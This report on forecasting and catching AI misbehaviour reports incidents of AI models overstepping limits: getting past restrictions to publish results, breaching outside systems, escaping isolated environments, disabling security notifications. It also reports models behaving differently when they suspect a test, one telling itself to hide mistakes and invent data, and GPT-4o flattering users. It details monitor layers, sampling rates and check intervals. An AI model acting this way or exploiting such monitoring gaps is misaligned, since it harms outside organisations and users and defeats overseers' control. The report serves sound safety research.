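Those replays were an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations begun by a different model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study by LASR Labs and AISI researchers, examined whether this matters. The researchers removed up to nine messages from the end of real coding conversations, had another model regenerate them, and asked judges how test-like the results looked. Which model wrote the original conversation still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in the judges' answers, however many messages were replaced. All the judges found conversations written by Claude models more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models. A replay may therefore look more or less like a test depending on which model held the original conversation, although this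 should matter less between successive versions from one company.

Li and colleagues also tested how well 12 models could distinguish evaluations from real use in 746 transcripts. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more likely to be an evaluation than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

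GPT-5.2's answers in OpenAI's study correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97. The gap may have more to do with the transcripts than with the models, so a figure for evaluation awareness is hard to interpret without a description of the tests and real conversations used to measure it. The figure also depends on how the models are asked. Questions that worked well for one model could work poorly for another, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately.

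Asking a model directly whether it is being tested gives roughly an upper limit on what it would notice by itself, if it answers honestly. Reading its reasoning gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that a simple classifier applied to the activations of six open models could distinguish test questions from ordinary chats, with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But at least 93.9% of the answers contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested, and the internal signal was little better than a random one at predicting which answers contained such a sign.

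The internal signal may reflect the format of the prompt rather than awareness of being evaluated. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that classifiers of this kind respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. Heidari and colleagues compared free-form chats with benchmark questions, so format may explain part of their result.

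### Does a model that recognises a test behave differently?

If a model recognises a test but behaves as it always would, the result is still valid. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, altered the activations of open models to make them more or less aware of being tested. This changed how the models behaved on safety tasks, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better because it expects a grade, or comply more readily with a harmful request because it thinks nobody will get hurt.

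Other studies disagree about how much awareness matters. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% between how they complied in the two settings. Heidari and colleagues review several more:

- Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open models and saw little change in their benchmark behaviour.
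- Aranguri and Bloom found that such reasoning made Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark.
- Schoen and colleagues found that it made models less likely to take covert actions.
- Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

Given the last result, discarding the runs in which a model mentions being tested may not solve the problem, because the remaining runs might be affected too.

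In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes Anthropic's attempt to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. When researchers weakened internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model talked less about being tested and misbehaved more. We would expect this if the model had been behaving well because it suspected a test. However, the researchers had chosen features that grew stronger during alignment training, so weakening them might also have undone some of the training's real benefits.

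A model's awareness of being tested can also grow without anyone training for it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed o3 through a period of reinforcement learning aimed at its capabilities in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. The share of alignment-test runs in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks.

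The later part of o3's training is harder to interpret. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% by the time of release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which. In another test, where the model was told that a high score would prevent its deployment, metagaming and misaligned actions both increased.

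These results don't give developers a general factor for awareness by which they could multiply the misbehaviour rate in a traditional test to get the rate in real use. Even the direction of the error depends on the model and the task.

According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though it tends to write down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, which had early access, concluded that this made its tests considerably less informative. Replaying real conversations avoids most of the cues that a model is being tested, but few real conversations exist that could be used to test for scheming or sabotage.

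### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, so a record of the conversation is not enough to replay its work. The files and websites it used may have changed since, and a single task can involve hundreds of commands. Giving the unreleased model real access to those tools would also risk the kind of harm that agents have already caused in tests.

Carroll and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent, which at the time ran on GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 take over the final turn. The simulator could consult four things:

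- the original run, so that it could return the same result for the same command, including any temporary failures
- a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, in which it could run some commands for real
- a database of past commands and what they had returned
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated ending to the same task and asked it which was real. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, and a different or more capable judge might notice things that it misses.

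A realistic simulation can still produce an inaccurate forecast. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own past work in simulation, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the published results do not include GPT-5.5's actual rates. The method is therefore less well tested for agents than for chat, although developers need it earliest for internal deployment.

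If a replay has the new model produce only the final turn, it misses faults that build up over a long task. When an agent works for many hours, its early choices determine what it finds later, and in a replay that begins near the end, the old model made those choices. OpenAI, writing about its safeguards for long-running models, said that an evaluation is most useful if it matches both the length and the mix of real tasks.

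### What outsiders can do with public conversations

The closest public substitute for a developer's private records is WildChat, the collection whose toxic messages showed the weakness of forecasts based on the worst few prompts. WildChat gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models and compared the results with OpenAI's private data. The conversations were two to three years out of date, and two thirds of them had at most two user messages. About 3% consisted only of a greeting.

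The estimates were nevertheless informative. In the main study, which included three of the models, they were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, which is clearly better than chance but not reliable enough to settle a close comparison. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to its rate in deployment.

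Predictions from WildChat were much worse for six behaviours connected with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. The typical gap is probably smaller, because that figure comes from raw ratios, which can become very large when a rate is close to zero, and the average error over all the misalignment categories was a factor of 3.6. Still, people in 2023 rarely gave chatbots long tasks with tools, so even a larger sample of WildChat would contain few such tasks.

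Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error on concealed uncertainty, because without the reasoning a grader can hardly tell that a model was less certain than its answer implied.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four developers to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misalignment in invented scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

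One explanation is that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. The other is that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as complying too readily or making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. They add that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but OpenAI made that one too.

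### What old conversations cannot show

The successive GPT-5 models were fairly similar, which made the forecasts easier. Carroll and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do, when people may start asking for new things. A developer has more need of a forecast when the jump is larger, but its old conversations are also less useful for making one.

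OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The harmful answer in the earlier chatbot example is only just common enough to measure. Estimates of low rates are also imprecise. The forecast of 1.3 extremist replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.4 corresponds to two or three replies in a sample of 200,000, and the actual rate was 4.6 per 100,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is far too rare for the method to measure. Carroll and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous kinds of conversation more often and correcting for this afterwards (importance sampling), but they have not yet tried it.

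The same graders produce both the forecast and the rate measured after release, so a match between them does not show that either is right. If the graders miss half of all deceptive replies both times, the two rates will still match. To detect misalignment, the graders rely heavily on the model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Tomek Korbak, who helped to develop deployment simulation, told Transformer that he was "deeply worried by the trend". If a model leaves its intentions out of its reasoning, the forecast and the measured rate could both understate how often it misbehaves.

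The forecasts for ChatGPT covered only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models, the coding agent and any conversation with an attached file. People with something to hide may be especially likely to refuse permission or use temporary chats. A company launching its first model has no past conversations of its own and would have to start with public ones.

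OpenAI's staff designed the method, its models graded the replies, and readers have to take the company's word for the outcomes because nobody else can see the records. Registering the forecasts publicly helps because outsiders can check whether they changed, and the paper also reports its failures. But outsiders still can't check the count of failures in real use. One of the four assessors with access to OpenAI's monitoring systems could perhaps run its own graders on a sample of real conversations and compare the results with the company's.

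## What did earlier tests miss, and how long did it take to notice?

In about May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods, and was letting its staff make limited, monitored use of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how this use revealed failures that the company's tests had missed.

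### Failures that appear only in long runs

The model sometimes acted outside the limits OpenAI had set. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test on a public benchmark, it had instructions to share its results only inside the company, but after about an hour it got past its restrictions and published them. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries cited them. The leak did no obvious damage because the results were useful research, but OpenAI could not undo it.

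Short tests can miss such failures because they end too soon. Statisticians describe this with the hazard, $h(t)$, which is the rate of failure at time $t$ among runs that have not yet failed. The probability of a failure by time $T$ is

$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right)$$

A one-hour test provides evidence only about the risk in the first hour. Suppose a model never breaks its limits in the first hour, but has a 1% chance of doing so in each hour after that. A thousand one-hour tests would find nothing. A 24-hour run would have about a 21% chance of revealing the problem, and ten such runs would have a 90% chance, while taking 240 hours of testing instead of 1,000.

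OpenAI gives two further reasons. Many of its controls checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but added up to something nobody would have approved. Its models were also worse at remembering their instructions during long runs, a problem that short tests are unlikely to reveal.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into new adversarial tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It also built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Staff got better tools for inspecting long sessions.

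OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

These results are encouraging but hard to assess, because OpenAI published no counts. If the model had originally failed seriously once in 1,000 runs, for example, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no serious failures in 1,000 replays even if nothing had improved. The replays could also unfold differently from the original runs, so the model did not always attempt the same thing again. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop if the command had not timed out. OpenAI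 also gives no dates for the incidents or the pause, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took.

### Fixing the failure or fixing its cause

Thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but argues that the company did not fix the underlying problem. He thinks the model's goals were overriding its instructions, and doubts that forgetfulness explains much of that. A monitor that catches the misbehaviour does not change the goals behind it. A more capable successor may find unanticipated ways around the monitor, and training against the known failures might teach a model to hide its misalignment. He also points out that the old system caught these incidents only after they happened, and that OpenAI does not explain how the new one would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

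OpenAI argues that developers need to learn from limited use because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. If a few people use a model under close monitoring, the company can find a failure while it affects few people, pause, and write tests for it before widening access. OpenAI reports that improving performance on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use.

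OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives a supporting example. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the company's chat system. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. It is hard to imagine a tester thinking of that in advance.

Thezvi accepts that gradual deployment gives early warnings, but objects to using each warning only to patch the latest failure. OpenAI could partly check whether such patches fix the underlying cause by writing tests from half of its recorded incidents, training the model on those, and measuring whether it also improves on the other half. If it improves only on the kinds of failure it trained on, thezvi is probably right that the cause remains.

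Limited use can also miss failures, and OpenAI acknowledges some of the reasons. Its researchers do a narrow range of work, safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next, and a rare failure may take prolonged observation to find. Some failures are too dangerous to wait for, so OpenAI looks for them with auditor agents, which repeatedly alter a task to try to make the model misbehave. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones.

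Even a test built from a real incident may not reproduce how a model behaves in use. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what we would expect if they were behaving well to impress testers. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in use, so the test was more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often they would misbehave.

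### An update that users liked

Tests can also miss a fault that is common and quick to appear. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before release.

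The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a training reward for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

Four kinds of check came before the launch:

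- **Offline evaluations** of things like maths, coding and personality generally looked good. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related subjects such as emotional reliance.
- **Safety evaluations** dealt mostly with harm caused by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health. It measured deception and invented facts largely to follow progress over time, so a poor result would not necessarily have stopped a launch.
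- **An A/B test**, in which a small number of users got the new version, suggested that they liked it.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test relied on measures that flattery can raise, such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers. Training had rewarded the model for approval, which the test then treated as a sign of quality. More users would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the new version, but would not have helped it judge whether that version was good for them.

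OpenAI launched the update because its test results were favourable, even though a few experts were uneasy about it. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was giving more weight to the automated tests and A/B results than to the experts. That is easy to see in hindsight, but to judge how much weight such unease deserves, we would also need to know how often experts have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and OpenAI doesn't say.

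OpenAI noticed the problem within about three days of starting the release. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring use and feedback, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a three-day delay could expose a very large number of people to the problem.

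OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to offer some updates first to volunteers who would comment on them. Their written comments might reveal problems that thumbs-up ratings miss. OpenAI also describes, on its alignment blog, a method in which a reasoning model reads real conversations for subtle signs that the user was not helped. The method is meant to work even when users don't realise that anything is wrong. Sycophancy would be hard to detect this way, because the people affected may react with pleasure.

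### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Many safety tests consist of one message and one reply. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that attackers extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that responds well to the first message may respond badly by the fifth. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, recommends ways to design, run and report better tests.

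Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, a romance scam in which the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question might seem harmless, but the conversation as a whole reveals an intention to target vulnerable people. To test for this, Anthropic has a second model play the user and respond to each of the tested model's replies, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

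If a single inappropriate reply counts as failing the whole conversation, longer conversations will fail more often even if the model does not get worse as they go on. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, a 20-reply conversation fails 18% of the time. Only a rate above 18% would suggest that something about the long conversation was weakening the model's safeguards. The distinction hardly matters to the victim, but it affects the remedy. The developer can reduce failures that simply accumulate by lowering the failure rate of each reply, but to resist gradual persuasion, the model has to keep track of where the conversation is heading.

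Researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. CFO Dive reports that single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks between 8% and 88%. Part of the increase may come from having more attempts, since four independent attempts with a 2% chance each would succeed at least once about 8% of the time. But the researchers concluded that the single-prompt rate does not reliably indicate how often attacks succeed when the attacker can adapt, so a buyer who chose a model by that rate could choose badly.

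These results seem to conflict with Carroll and colleagues' finding that continuing their replayed conversations for several turns barely changed the estimates. The results probably differ because Carroll and colleagues sampled ordinary conversations, in which few people keep pressing the model to comply, while Cisco tested deliberate attackers. A developer could therefore forecast a harm's overall prevalence well from single replies and still underestimate how much harmful output a determined person can obtain.

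Anthropic also warns against counting refusals as successes. A model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test of refusals, but a person in crisis may need sympathy and directions to human help. Business Standard adds that automated graders can pass an answer that contains harmful information because it includes a warning. Even a test that runs long enough can miss the harm if it measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's A/B test did.

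### Harm that takes weeks

Some effects depend on a person's whole history with a system. In its first statement on GPT-4o, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A tester with a new account has no such history with the model, and the model has no memories of the tester.

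Developers can run many tests in parallel, but a harm that takes weeks of use to develop will not appear in a shorter trial. Suppose a chatbot makes one daily user in a hundred emotionally dependent, but only in the fifth week. A one-week trial with 100,000 daily users would produce at least 700,000 conversations but no cases. A five-week trial with only 300 daily users would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

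Seeing a case is also much easier than showing that the chatbot caused it. Some people would become lonely or dependent over any five weeks, so researchers have to compare users with a randomly chosen group that doesn't use the chatbot or uses a different version. If 5% of the comparison group and 6% of the users had the problem, each group would need about 8,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Outside evaluators cannot run such a study in the short time they usually get before release. A developer could run it during a limited release, or study an existing model for clues about the next one.

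### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

Most of the incidents AI developers reported in 2026 happened during training or testing, though several affected outside organisations. The table gives the dates of the main cases, along with the GPT-4o update for comparison. A blank means no date is known.

| Incident | Testing or use | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | General use | From 24 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 | Week of 28 April 2025 |
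| Six further OpenAI cases | Training and testing | From October 2025 | | September 2026 |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Testing | From April 2026 | 21–30 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Internal use and testing | | | 20 July 2026 |
| Hugging Face breach | Testing | 11–13 July 2026 | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI, that its agents were responsible) | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
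| AISI's hacking exercise | Testing | July 2026 | | 4 August 2026 |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet | Training | 20 September 2026 | Within 15 minutes | By 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic's breaches had the longest delay that can be calculated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began reviewing its old test records in response to OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. It found three occasions on which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The first happened in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so it went unrecognised for at least 11 weeks. Once Anthropic had a reason to search its transcripts, it found the breaches within nine days. It could have shortened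 the delay by reading the transcripts sooner, but not by running more tests.

The Hugging Face breach also had warning signs. OpenAI's technical report lists two earlier episodes in the same testing environment. In May, agents used an internal system in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July, agents compromised that system and caused an outage. The attack on Hugging Face followed on 11–13 July. OpenAI did not establish that its agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, as Fortune also reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

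That same day, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, whose work inside the company it had installed monitors for. But it had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running in the cybersecurity tests where the breach began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. OpenAI was also not using the safeguards from its public products there, though the technical report states that they would have identified the activity as unsafe.

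In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases from training and testing, the earliest from the previous October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, sometimes wrote notes telling its future self to hide mistakes and invent missing data. About 2% of its internal summaries contained such notes. At that rate, a reviewer able to recognise the problem would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such note in a random sample of 150 summaries.

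OpenAI now aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a closer look, with a slower process for complicated ones. These targets limit the time between discovery and disclosure, but not the time before discovery, which was the longer part of the delay in Anthropic's case.

Understanding an incident can take longer still. AISI published its report on 4 August, but an independent report and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examined what the nine runs revealed about Mythos 5's alignment, did not appear until 23 October. A developer deciding during those 11 weeks whether to keep a model in use would have known what it did but not fully why.

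### How quickly can monitors raise an alarm?

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the monitoring system the company expanded after the Hugging Face breach. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system now covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as all internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent.

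The system has several layers, so that checks needing little computation can cover most activity, with more intensive ones kept for whatever looks suspicious. Simple classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's activations. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and for sensitive work another automated step compares the transcript with other records, such as network logs. Serious cases go to a person.

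The company has reported two alert times, which come from very different kinds of evidence.

OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene. But the company built the expanded monitoring system after studying this incident, so the replay shows that the system would catch the same attack again, but is much weaker evidence that it would catch a new one. According to Diario TI, nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

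An OpenAI model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began examining the alert three minutes later, while training was still under way. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days to strengthen their containment.

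The live case is better evidence, because nobody knew in advance what the monitors had to find and real staff had to respond. But it is only one case, and the monitors caught it. The reported alert time would still be 15 minutes if they had missed other escapes that month. To estimate how much the monitors miss, OpenAI needs checks that do not depend on their alerts, and its account lists audits of internal activity and simulated attacks among its methods.

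Part of the system provides such a check automatically, because OpenAI sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that the first classifiers pass as harmless. If the classifiers always miss some new kind of misbehaviour, the chance that at least one instance reaches the reviewer is 5% after one instance, about 51% after 14 and 95% after 59. Random checks will therefore reveal a repeated fault fairly soon but will usually miss a single serious event. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the most sensitive activity, including advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex use, skips the classifiers and goes directly to the reviewer.

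Alert times also depend on how often the reviewer checks. For that sensitive activity, it checks at the end of each of the agent's turns and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. An agent may work for a long time before either happens, so OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes. If checks are 30 minutes apart and an incident begins at a random moment between them, the reviewer can see it after 15 minutes on average and 30 at most. The investigation and human response then take more time.

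Such a delay would have mattered little in the Hugging Face case, because the agents took more than a day to get from their first escape to the breach. An agent that could do its damage in ten minutes would usually finish before the next check.

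## How soon after release can a rise in harm be detected?

Once a model is in use, its developer can count failures every day and compare the total with the number it expected. Frequent checks should reveal a rise sooner, but each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real rise.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, provided that the tester chooses the sample size in advance and runs the test once. People watching a live service instead test Monday's conversations, add Tuesday's and test again, and so on, raising the alarm the first time a result is significant. With ten evenly spaced checks of the accumulated data, a standard two-sided test gives a false alarm about 19% of the time. With 50 checks the figure is about 32%, and if the checks never stop, a false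 alarm is eventually certain.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) demonstrate the problem with a simulated coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They calculated a lower limit for the chance of heads at up to 100 points in each sequence of flips, with a permitted error of 10%. The usual formula stayed within that error rate at any single point, but the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

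One remedy is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the checks. If the first check gets half of a 5% allowance, the second a quarter and so on, the total never exceeds 5%, but the tenth check gets only 0.005%. A more gradual division gives the tenth check 0.03%. Both are stricter than necessary, which delays the detection of real rises, because they don't account for the overlap between checks. Tuesday's record contains all of Monday's, so the two results are usually similar.

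### A test that allows constant checking

Sequential tests avoid this problem. The classic one, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, compares two possible failure rates. Suppose a chatbot normally fails in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and its developer wants to know if the rate has doubled to 20. After $n$ reviewed conversations with $k$ failures, the likelihood ratio shows how much better the higher rate explains the record:

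$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^k \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k} \approx 2^k\, e^{-0.0001n}$$

Each failure doubles the ratio, and every 10,000 conversations without a failure reduce it by about 63%. The developer can check the ratio after every conversation and raise the alarm when it reaches 20.

The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and keeps betting, at fair odds, that the failure rate has doubled. If the rate hasn't changed, she has no advantage, so her chance of reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. If the alarm is raised only when the ratio reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over all the checks.

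If the rate really has doubled, the logarithm of the ratio grows by this average amount per conversation:

$$p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \approx 0.0000386$$

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio has to reach $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, which takes about 78,000 reviewed conversations on average. By then the reviewers will have found about 16 failures, compared with the eight expected if the rate had not risen. The exact average is about 8% higher, because the last failure usually pushes the ratio above 20 instead of exactly to it.

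If the developer reviews only a random 1% of conversations, the chatbot will have held 7.8 million by the time of the alarm, which takes about eight days at a million a day. There will have been about 1,560 failures, half due to the rise.

| Rise in failures per 100,000 | Reviewed conversations needed, on average | All conversations, if 1% are reviewed | Time at 1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
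| From 10 to 15 | 277,000 | 27.7 million | 4 weeks |
| From 10 to 20 | 78,000 | 7.8 million | 8 days |
| From 1 to 2 | 780,000 | 78 million | 11 weeks |
| From 0.1 to 0.2 | 7.8 million | 780 million | 2 years |

It takes about 16 failures to detect a doubling in the failure rate, whatever the starting rate, so detecting one from a rate 100 times lower means reviewing 100 times as many conversations. Large rises are much easier to detect. If failures rose from 10 to 100 per 100,000 conversations, reviewing fewer than 3,000 conversations would be enough on average.

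The developer could also have an automated grader check every conversation. If the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags 50 clean conversations in 100,000, a rise from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000 appears as a rise from 60 to 70 flags. Detecting that takes about 380,000 graded conversations, which is less than half a day of traffic. An error-prone grader that checks every conversation can therefore detect the rise sooner than a perfect reviewer who reads 1% of them, as long as the grader's error rate stays constant.

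Developers watch for many kinds of failure at once. OpenAI's deployment simulations tracked 20, and running 20 tests would give far more false alarms than running one. If each test raises the alarm at 400 instead of 20, the chance of any false alarm is again at most 5%, but the delay is about twice as long because $\ln 400$ is twice $\ln 20$.

### The normal rate moves too

So far we have assumed that the normal rate is exactly 10 per 100,000. If it is really 12, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 20%. If it is above 14.4, the test will eventually raise an alarm even if the rate has not risen.

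Real rates of misbehaviour vary by at least this much. The OpenAI researchers who developed deployment simulation compared weekly rates in ChatGPT across successive GPT-5 models. For the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it did between one model and the next. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between models was greater, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions and made other adjustments during these periods, so users were not the only source of variation.

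The rate in the last week before an update is therefore a poor baseline for the first week after it. A small rise may be normal variation, and a real rise may be hidden if the rate would otherwise have been low that week. A threefold rise, like the one in GPT-5.4's false claims about its tools, is much easier to distinguish from normal variation.

A developer can allow for week-to-week variation by using the top of the normal range as the baseline. If ordinary weeks vary between 7 and 14 failures per 100,000 conversations, the developer can test for a rise from 14 to 20. This requires reviewing about 264,000 conversations, more than three times as many as testing for a rise from 10 to 20.

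Another way to detect a rise in harm is to keep the old model running for a random half of users, so that school holidays and news events affect both groups alike. If the new model fails twice as often as the old one, the developer needs to review about 350,000 conversations across the two groups to detect the difference. This comparison would miss a rise that affects both models, such as one caused by a new method of attack.

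### Monitoring without a known failure rate

Wald's test needs two rates stated in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas removed that requirement with a method that later work has used as its starting point. Before release, testers calculate an upper confidence limit, $U_0$, for the model's average error. After release, they keep updating a lower limit, $L_t$, for its average error in use. They choose a formula for $L_t$ that remains valid however often they check, and raise the alarm when

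$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount of deterioration they are willing to tolerate.

The tolerance allows the monitor to ignore changes that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted pictures of handwritten digits in several ways and fed them to a model trained on clean ones. Only one distortion, moving the digits within the picture, consistently caused an alarm, although it was arguably the one that would trouble a human reader least. A monitor that looked for strange pictures might have raised the alarm for distortions that did little or no harm.

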